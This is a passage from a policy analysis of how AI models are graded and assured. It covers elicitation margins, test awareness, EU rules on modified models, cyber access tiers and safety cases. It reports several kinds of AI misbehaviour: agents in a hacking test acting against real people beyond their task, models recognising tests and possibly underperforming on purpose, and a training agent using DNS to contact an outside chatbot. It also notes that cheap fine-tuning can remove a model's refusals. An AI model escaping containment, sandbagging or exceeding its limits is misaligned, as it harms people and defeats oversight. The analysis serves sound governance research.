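Graders can allow for future gains by leaving a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where safeguards begin at a level of ability below the one known to be dangerous. In METR's template, the margin depends on how uncertain the evaluators are. The template also has the developer set trigger points for light and full retests, and estimate when it will reach higher tiers.

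A margin is no longer enough once elicitation improves by more than the margin allows for. Suppose the example model would reach a stricter tier if it performed as though it had four times its training compute. Its evaluators expect better elicitation to bring a threefold gain every six months, so they require a threefold margin. The model has a fourfold margin, so it gets the lower tier.

| Months after release | Gain since release | Further gain needed to reach the stricter tier | Result of a retest |
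|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | Lower tier |
| 6 | 3 | 1.3 | Stricter tier, because the margin is below 3 |
| 12 | 9 | None | Stricter tier, already past the threshold |

The model reaches the threshold after

6 × log 4 ÷ log 3 ≈ 7.6 months.

If the evaluators retest after six months, they move the model up in time, but if they wait twelve, it spends more than four months with too few safeguards. A twelve-month margin would have required room for a ninefold gain, which would have put the model in the stricter tier from the start. The timing also depends on the forecast. If gains were fivefold every six months, the model would cross the threshold after about 5.2 months, before even the earlier retest.

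Retests can also be delayed. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its highest-risk tests of this kind and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. In the example above, a two-month delay to the six-month retest would allow the model to cross the threshold before it was retested.

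AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and has since tightened the controls. The tighter controls were clearly necessary, but an agent with less access may also show less of what it can do. A realistic offline copy can make up for some of the difference, which is one reason the Firefox study was expensive.

Retesting works best if the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, because it can then add safeguards when the grade rises. For published weights, the margin has to cover gains for as long as people use the model. At the hypothetical rate, three years would bring a 729-fold gain (3^6). Gains probably level off well before that because a fixed set of weights contains limited knowledge, but Davidson and colleagues found it unclear how much the techniques could improve a model in combination. A strict grader would therefore have to put almost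 every capable open model in the top tier, since any lower grade would rely on a guess about future gains.

Forecasts of what other people will release also matter. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for two slightly earlier open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, a software maker can therefore expect attackers to have an open model with a similar ability within about half a year.

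Under METR's template, a developer no longer has to protect a model's weights once somebody has published the weights of a more capable model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the stronger model's release doesn't make the weaker one any less dangerous to use, so it is a poor reason to relax other safeguards.

### Tests that a model recognises

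A test can also understate danger because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models now often consider whether they are being tested. This mainly affects tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will sabotage its developer's work, but it could also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately performed badly.

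Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's published figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

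Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, that it recognises the test in 43% of them, and that recognition always prevents misbehaviour. If the other 57% of runs resemble real use, the true rate is

1% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.8%.

That correction is small. But if the tests the model recognises are mostly those with the highest stakes, the remaining runs contain little evidence about high-stakes situations, where the true rate could be far higher. Running the same tests thousands more times would reduce the statistical error but not this bias.

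Anthropic acknowledged in the limitations section of its August risk report that test awareness might be more common than it believed and that its models might have stronger covert abilities. A margin for better prompts and tools doesn't cover either possibility. The developer would need separate evidence, such as a comparison of the model's behaviour in obvious tests and in ordinary work.

### Why certified software needs no such margin

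Aircraft manufacturers don't have to allow for better elicitation. The program that controls an aircraft's thrust reversers responds to the same inputs in the same way unless someone changes it, and a pilot can't get a new function out of it by rewording a command. If the setting changes, for instance because an airline starts using shorter runways, engineers have to reconsider the hazards, but they already know what the software does.

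Changing the setting in which a general-purpose model is used can also change what it does. If the hospital supplier connects its triage assistant to patient records and a dose calculator, the assistant can harm patients in new ways. It may also be able to do things the model couldn't do in any earlier test.

A released model is more like a browser than like aircraft software. Firefox's code doesn't change between updates, but using it becomes more dangerous when attackers learn about a flaw. Security engineers therefore treat a browser's safety as temporary and keep sending out fixes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the unpublished flaw from the Epoch AI study on 27 October, and both Firefox and Chrome now release weekly updates. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but it can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

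## How modification changes a released model's tier

Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune the model, merge it with another or compress it. Unlike better prompts and tools, these methods change the weights, and someone then has to decide whether the original grade still applies to the new version.

### Change control for certified products

Industries that certify products approve one version and then assess what each change affects. For instance, the FAA's acceptance of a reusable software component applies only while the component is unchanged.

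CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains the general test in EU product law. A modified product counts as new if the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the first risk assessment and creates a different hazard or a higher risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The manufacturer has to assess the product again but can skip tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

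Engineers can save a lot of work by skipping tests after a change, but only if they know what the change doesn't affect. If they rewrite the cabin-lighting program on a properly partitioned aircraft computer, their evidence about the flight controls still holds. Fine-tuning the example model on recipes, however, could change its advice about drug doses, so a careful grader would have to repeat nearly every test.

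The AI Act applies a similar rule to high-risk systems. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider can avoid reassessment by describing planned changes in the first assessment. The hospital supplier could state there that it will retrain its triage assistant every year on recent notes, and set limits on how much the assistant's performance may change.

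Replacing the example model with a newer one is harder to classify. CERRE thinks the classification depends on whether the replacement was anticipated in the first assessment, which gives suppliers a reason to define that assessment broadly.

Even a planned change to one AI system can cause problems in another that relies on it. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system rates each surgical patient's risk, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's maker updates it on newer patient data, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, because its maker tested it with the old ratings. The combination has changed even though neither system has had a substantial modification.

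### The one-third rule for models

General-purpose models have no intended purpose and no first assessment of this kind, so the EU needed another test for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the new version if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the line is

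3.6×10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

At the chip price and efficiency used earlier, fine-tuning the example model would cost roughly this much:

| Compute for fine-tuning (FLOP) | Tokens | Share of original compute | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 billion | 0.03% | $14,000 |
| 7.2×10^23 | 300 billion | 2% | $1 million |
| 1.2×10^25 | 5 trillion | 33% | $17 million |

Only a company whose modification exceeds the threshold in the table's last row becomes a provider. If the original model is in the lower tier, the company's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the European Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the upper tier's duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be this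 large and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

An earlier draft set a fixed threshold of roughly 3×10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. That is about a quarter of the example model's present threshold. The European Commission made the final threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

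If a modifier can't learn or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This can make the rule much stricter. A company that fine-tunes the example model with 5×10^24 FLOP becomes its provider only if it can't learn or estimate the original compute. For a lower-tier model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, the threshold falls from 3×10^24 FLOP to 3.3×10^22, which is about 0.4% of the original compute.

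The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, however much compute it uses. The Commission's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have treated some large changes by the developer as creating a distinct model. Under the final version, the developer must keep the documentation up to date, count compute throughout the model's life and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing the risks. If it trained a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and added 2×10^24 after release, the model would apparently move into the upper tier.

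### Modifications that add up

The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications by another company. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points this out and advises companies to keep a running total of compute in case the modifications count together. If a company fine-tunes the example model four times, using 4×10^24 FLOP each time, each round uses 11% of the original compute and all four together use 44%. The Commission hasn't said which figure determines whether the company is a provider.

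Different companies can also modify a model one after another. If each treats the version it received as the original and adds 30%, three rounds multiply the total compute by

1.3^3 ≈ 2.2,

and none of them crosses the line.

Another gap affects models just below the upper tier. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another company fine-tunes it with 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used only 31% of the original compute, so the one-third criterion doesn't make it a provider, and the original developer didn't make the change. The same could happen to any model trained with more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the draft gave the modifier the upper tier's duties in this case if it knew, or should have known, that the total exceeded 10^25. Under the final guidelines, the Commission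 could still decide that the change was significant, since one-third is only an indication, or designate the model as having systemic risk.

When a modification falls below the threshold, it isn't clear who has to account for it. Orrick finds no answer in the Act or the guidelines and infers that the original developer remains responsible, perhaps unless the modifier sells the new version under its own name. But the Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the developer anything. Orrick suggests contracts that require reports, allow audits and restrict some changes. Such terms are difficult to combine with open-source release, because the EU's open-source exemptions require a licence that lets people modify the model freely, though the European Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

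### Small modifications with large effects

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Heim and Koessler estimate that ordinary fine-tuning uses about 1% of training compute. In Davidson and colleagues' study, training on human feedback made a model much better at following instructions but did not improve its results on many other tests. A modification can therefore greatly change one kind of behaviour while using far less than a third of the original compute and barely changing the model's score on a general benchmark.

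Refusals are one kind of behaviour that someone may want to change. Suppose, hypothetically, that fine-tuning on 10 million tokens is enough to stop the example model from refusing to help with cyberattacks. This takes

6 × 4×10^11 × 10^7 = 2.4×10^19 FLOP,

which costs about $33 and is 500,000 times below the line.

Whether a model's tier is still right after it loses its refusals depends on whether the tier takes safeguards into account. The European Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of the upper tier, so the model is still in the right tier. It is still more dangerous, because the developer was relying on those refusals to reduce the risk. Under a scheme that lets safeguards lower the tier, as the Oxford memo's risk budget would, the tier becomes too low.

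A modification that adds a dangerous ability is a problem for either kind of scheme, but it is probably harder to make. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) says that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. If this is right, a developer planning to release its weights should get more lasting protection from leaving hazardous biology out of the training data than from training the model to refuse questions about it. Undoing the refusals only requires changing how the model responds, while adding the missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and teaching it to the model.

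Leaving data out of training has limits too. An attacker may be able to put the missing documents in the prompt. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which a developer can't leave out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose using how much a modification changes a model's behaviour as one factor in deciding whether the result is a new model. A regulator could measure the change directly or predict it from facts about the modification. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

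To measure it directly, an evaluator can test both versions and estimate their levels in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the two profiles is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |change 1| + |change 2| + |change 3| + |change 4|.

The evaluator could instead use only the largest difference. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it covers every domain, and because the distances from successive changes add up exactly if the changes don't reverse each other. Three invented modifications show how much the choice matters:

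| Modification | Changes in the four domains | Sum | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better at everything | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Much better in one domain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops refusing dangerous requests | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a regulator set the threshold at a sum of 1.1, only the first would count as a new model, although the other two might worry a safety engineer more. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change even if its capabilities don't. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the details to future work.

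An evaluator can also compare the two versions' answers question by question. The study recommends a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

The full measure uses the probability that each version gives to every possible answer. A simpler form uses only the answers they choose. Suppose both versions answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Two independent models with that accuracy would choose the same answer about 65% of the time:

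0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653.

If the two versions actually agree on 90% of the questions, the result is

(0.9 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71.

A score of 1 means the versions always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would. Here the modification changed a fair number of answers, even though accuracy stayed the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because question-by-question results depend heavily on which questions the evaluator picks. That dependence may be useful when a tier is based on specific dangers. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks could ask only about them, so averaging with other topics wouldn't hide a change in that area.

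The second approach takes less work. Instead of testing the new version thoroughly, a regulator looks at facts such as the compute used, the money spent, the amount and variety of data, or the number of parameters changed. Some of these don't apply to every method of modification. Quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision, involves no training data and so little computation that the study doesn't treat compute as a useful measure of it.

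The regulator would first have to show that these facts predict changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that researchers apply each common method to several models in varying amounts, measure how much the models' profiles change, and set a limit only if the prediction is accurate enough. The European Commission chose its one-third threshold because it expects modifications of that size to change a model significantly, but it presents no such experiments. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't offer an alternative figure because they consider the choice of threshold a matter of policy.

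Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can establish, before a model's release, a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change it, and they doubt that anyone will develop one soon. In general, nobody can tell what a neural network will learn from new data before seeing the data. If a developer could establish such a limit, the original grade could cover every modification within it, much as a medical supplier's plan covers yearly retraining.

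This is a serious problem for the one-third rule. The European Commission justifies holding those who make large modifications responsible partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk. That implies the developer can foresee the effects of smaller changes, but if the study is right, developers often can't. A developer can fine-tune its own model in the ways it expects others to try, but the results apply only to those modifications.

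### CERRE's proposals for evolving systems

The CERRE paper, published in June 2026, is mostly about high-risk systems and makes six recommendations for the guidance the EU's AI Office is preparing. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that supported its series or commented on it, but its author, Daniel Schnurr, is solely responsible for its conclusions.

CERRE's first proposal is to explain when a change affects compliance, with lists of examples that do and don't. It would sort changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the people responsible for oversight. This is broader than the one-third rule, which doesn't cover a supplier that switches off a filter without changing the weights.

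The second recommendation concerns changes of purpose and would also keep routine updates out of the regime, because companies might otherwise put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. Since small updates can add up to a large change, CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of their combined effect. Suppose the triage assistant originally misses 2% of urgent patients, and each of six updates adds 0.2 percentage points. No single update looks important, but the assistant now misses 3.2%. An evaluator who compares each version only with the previous one would never see the full increase. CERRE warns that these checks would add to the compliance burden, though comparing the latest version with the first should take much less work than reassessing every update.

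The same kind of check would help with general-purpose models, but it needs a recorded starting point. Products built on these models usually have no first assessment to compare with. In its third recommendation, CERRE asks the AI Office to clarify when such products become high-risk, including when employees gradually start using a general chatbot to compare job applicants, or when an agent takes on a task like this that nobody planned for it. A dated set of test results for every released model would provide part of the missing baseline.

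The other recommendations are to define when testing with real users counts as putting a product on the market, to specify what companies must tell each other about changes, and to align terms across EU laws. The duty to share information matters most for keeping a grade accurate. CERRE finds that a company that modifies a high-risk system currently has no direct duty to notify the original provider.

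### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can control many of these changes. If the hospital supplier wants to fine-tune the example model, it has to send its data to the developer, which can inspect the data, test the new version and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The European Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the developer or the supplier counts as the modifier.

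Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, because people can keep copies on their own computers and pass them on. A regulator can still move the model to a higher tier, but any new safeguards won't reach those copies. The grade at release should therefore cover the versions people are likely to make, as well as the one the developer tested.

The one-third rule is a poor guide to what those versions might be. It identifies companies that can spend $17 million on chips, but a criminal group might do a lot of damage with much less. A grader could instead give a trusted team the budget a realistic attacker might have and let them make the model as dangerous as possible before release. For the example model, $1 million pays for fine-tuning on 300 billion tokens, which is about 2% of the cost of the original training run. If the resulting version belongs in a higher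 tier, the published model should start in that tier.

This test has weaknesses. The team may miss a method that somebody else finds later, and cheaper chips will let future attackers do more with the same budget. The team also creates a dangerous model, which it has to guard or destroy.

The test could also lead a regulator to restrict many useful models. Published weights let a hospital fine-tune a model without sending patient records to another company, and they let outside researchers examine it. A developer can't take back weights once it has published them, so if it isn't sure of the grade, it can offer the model through its own service first and publish the weights later, when it knows more about what people can make the model do.

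## Dividing assurance between the model and its uses

Compute and capability tiers don't account for the harm a mistake would do in a hospital, hazard classes don't account for misuse, and any of these grades can go out of date. Engineers, companies and policy researchers have proposed ways to keep grading without relying on a single grade. Each proposal helps meet at least one of the conditions that aircraft grading relies on: the grader knows the use, nobody can easily lower the grade without lowering the danger, and the grade stays valid after release.

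### A floor for the model and a grade for each use

A regulator could set a minimum level of assurance for the example model, based on what it could do regardless of who used it, and give each product a further grade based on its own hazards. The developer would have to meet the minimum whatever its customers built, and a deployer could add to that minimum but not reduce it.

| Product | Floor, met by the developer | Added by the deployer |
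|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Tests and safeguards against help with weapons and hacking | Nothing, if it keeps the safeguards on |
| Hospital assistant | The same | Class C |
| Plant agent without other protection | The same | SIL 4, or an independent trip |

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case that can include both grades. The paper defines a safety case as covering a specific use in a specific setting. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and a BIG safety case links several arguments. The top one is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. Below it, a system argument covers the system's hazards in its setting and the safety requirements derived from them. The system argument depends on an argument about each model in the system. For a general-purpose model, the developer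 argues that each dangerous capability either can't cause an unacceptable outcome or has controls that reduce its risk enough.

Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, so they think the developer can't show that the example model is safe in general. But some behaviours, such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining human oversight, concern them in any context. They want high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and they want its safety assessed as soon as someone has chosen a use for it.

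The deployer's part of the assurance requires knowledge that no test of the model would provide. One example comes from intensive care, where the standard procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug through a drip. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that followed the procedure exactly could delay treatment. The hospital supplier can learn this by watching nurses work, but the model's developer probably never would.

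Two-part grading therefore mainly helps with the problem of unknown use, and it needn't cost much. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, 20 of them high-risk, grading the model for an assumed low-risk use cost 301 units in total. If the floor costs the developer 5 units instead of 1, the total is

5 + 1,000 × 0.1 + 20 × 10 = 305.

As before, the scheme fails if the 20 high-risk companies don't notice that they need the higher grade. A regulator could make the high grade the default, as IEC 62304 does. If each of the other 980 companies then spent 0.5 units justifying a lower grade, the total would rise to 795. Makers of harmless products would have good reason to object, because they would spend 490 of those units confirming that their products don't need the high grade.

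### What has to pass between developer and deployer

Habli and colleagues show how evidence about a product can lead developers to change its model. Their example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The original system recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers added a penalty for large changes, altered the system's inputs and retrained it, which cut the rate to 8%.

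The hospital supplier can trace a hazard just as far, but it then reaches weights that it usually can't retrain. Like a carmaker that buys a component developed out of context, it depends on what the developer discloses:

- the weaknesses the developer has found, and the conditions that bring them out
- the tools, prompts and number of attempts in its tests, so that the supplier can tell whether its own set-up goes further
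- the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, and how often they fail
- every change to the model, before it happens

The supplier also has to report incidents back, since a fault in one hospital may affect every other product on the same weights.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give, but an agreement can't solve every problem. A failure rate from the developer's tests may not hold for one hospital's notes. A full account of successful attacks would help attackers as well as customers. A company that downloads published weights may have no contract with the developer. If a nurse asks a travel assistant about a drug dose, nobody has assessed that use.

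OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. An inference provider hosts and runs models, sometimes ones that another company trained. It makes sense to include providers because, once a developer has published a model's weights, the provider hosting the model may be the only company that can see how people use it. Requirements on providers would still not cover a criminal who runs the weights on their own computers.

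### Duties on the company

A law can also attach duties to the company that develops the models instead of to each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest identifying the companies to regulate by something like annual spending on AI research and development. They think the law shouldn't focus on the properties of individual models because too much depends on the company's conduct, including how it protects its models and uses them internally.

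The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 supports duties that begin before a model is released. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the OpenAI model mainly responsible was a research model that the company did not plan to release, so duties that began only at release would have come too late.

The EU's Code of Practice already contains some company-wide duties. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT), explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. But these duties still depend on the model's grade, because they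 apply only to companies with a model in the upper tier.

A company would find it harder to avoid a spending threshold by adjusting one model. At the chip price used earlier, ten training runs just below 10^26 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. None of the resulting models would be a frontier model under California's SB 53, but a rule covering companies that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year would apply if the runs took place within a year. The company could still move spending to a partner, and some companies might keep their spending just below the threshold.

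The cost to a large company would be modest, because it could run one security team and one risk committee for all its models. But small developers, which an entity-based rule would exempt, can also build dangerous models. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that costs $139 million to train today will cost about $4 million in two years, which an exempt company could easily afford. Exempting small developers would suit David Sacks, who worries about the burden on start-ups. OpenAI wants Congress to base mandatory national rules on capability. The regulator would also learn nothing from company-wide duties about how models are used in hospitals or chemical plants, so those duties can't replace grades for uses.

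### Access tiers for hazardous abilities

Developers can also vary who may use an ability. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels in May:

| Access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Anyone | General use, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted defenders | Most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes |
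| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised attacks on systems to test their security |

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access levels with a published software flaw. At the default level, the model refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. With trusted access, it writes the code for a test environment but won't run it against a live target, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login protection, while organisations could instead confirm that their own login system had it. OpenAI said it would still block malicious activity by vetted users, such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems.

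OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. The levels therefore determined how much access users had to much the same ability.

In August, OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme for defenders into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) gives results from OpenAI's internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques. The standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% when used through Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95.0%. Blue users get very little extra help with this kind of work, so the important boundary is between Blue and Red.

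In November, OpenAI added *GPT‑6 Cyber* to the programme. OpenAI says it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. To use the model, an organisation needs Red access and separate approval, and must sign in through single sign-on with multi-factor login.

With access tiers, the developer knows something about how the model will be used, because applicants have to explain who they are and what they do. Tiers also help a grade stay valid, since the developer can withdraw access or tighten the rules when it learns something new. But they give attackers a reason to pose as defenders or steal defenders' accounts, because an attacker with approved access no longer needs a clever prompt. Anterola and colleagues calculated that controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of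 the level under public access to keep the added harm from Mythos Preview below $1 billion. OpenAI's completion rates don't show whether its vetting achieves anything close to that, because exposure also depends on who gets approved.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, object to leaving these decisions to developers. They want an independent body to define three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. It would assess each system's capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, then apply the highest tier indicated by any of these, so a harmless purpose couldn't lower the tier. The plant agent would be in the top tier because it controls critical infrastructure. The travel assistant might be there too because the example model is so capable, and tourists would then have to identify themselves to plan a holiday.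 This is the earlier problem of grading for the worst credible use, but here customers also lose some privacy.

Toh and Jain would ban publishing the weights of top-tier models. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model, for under $200. Supporters of open weights have good objections to such a ban. Toh and Jain acknowledge that published weights allow private use, independent audits and adaptation to neglected languages, and that a 2024 US government review found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Access tiers also lose much of their value once somebody else publishes a similar model. GLM-5.3, which people can run without being vetted, built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

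### Safety cases that change with the model and its setting

A safety case can go out of date just as a grade can, so Habli and colleagues want developers to keep revising it as evidence arrives and the setting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies a version of this idea to OpenAI's own models. The company divides a model's life into three stages:

| Stage | Setting | Main protections |
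|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review has to cover both the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The argument for safety depends on how the model is used, so it can change even when the weights stay the same. During research, OpenAI relies on keeping the model contained because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself. Once employees use the model for real work, containment is no longer enough to show that it is safe, and OpenAI also needs evidence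 about its behaviour. It gets some of this evidence by replaying records of past coding work and seeing what the new model does.

An incident on 20 September showed why even the research argument needed revision. An agent in training used the system that translates internet names into addresses (DNS) to send questions to an external chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. A central control can now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem, although a job should now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

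These reviews can stop a release. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Such decisions make the reviews more credible, but OpenAI's own staff still judge the evidence, with oversight from a board committee. This design therefore helps most with keeping assurance valid over time and does little to prevent a company from choosing a convenient argument.

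Safety cases have critics within safety engineering too. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, and other industries followed after their own disasters. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no robust evidence that regulation by safety case works, and that organisations adopt the method because it seems sensible. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for its AI can easily match those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

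### Whether to grade at all

The best practical argument for grading is that there are too few people to examine everything thoroughly. The EU unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Suppose that a full review of one model takes two person-years and a light one takes two weeks, or 0.04 person-years. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Full reviews of all of them would take

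165 × 2 = 330 person-years,

or more than nine years for the whole unit. If only the 15 most capable got a full review, the work would take

15 × 2 + 150 × 0.04 = 36 person-years,

which is one year. These durations are guesses, but doubling or halving them wouldn't make full reviews for everyone practical.

Outside assessors can do some of the work, but they are scarce too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, so two leading developers depend partly on the same assessor. OpenAI supports two California bills that might increase the supply of assessors, one on infrastructure for independent assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

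Experts generally want more outside scrutiny. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits were technically feasible. But the survey asked respondents to assume that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators, so the results don't account for the shortage of assessors. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry.

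Published cost estimates are too limited to show how much grading saves. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for high-risk systems would cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. Suppliers of systems outside the high-risk class would have only minimal duties. The estimate came before the EU added rules for general-purpose models, and no published study seems to break down the cost of assuring those models by tier. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, but that figure is for a single safeguard.

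The alternative is to hold every frontier model to one high standard. Companies and regulators would no longer argue about which tier a model belongs in, and developers would gain nothing by testing weakly to get a lower tier. The argument for a single standard is strong for the most capable models, since a regulator that rounds up uncertain harm estimates may put nearly all of them in the top tier anyway, in which case grading them separately saves little.

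But somebody still has to decide which models count as frontier models, and the incentive to stay just outside that group grows with the cost of the standard. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in training compute was worth $100 million to a developer, and duties costing $20 million kept models below the line if they would otherwise have used up to 1.6×10^25 FLOP. If the uniform standard cost $50 million, the limit would be

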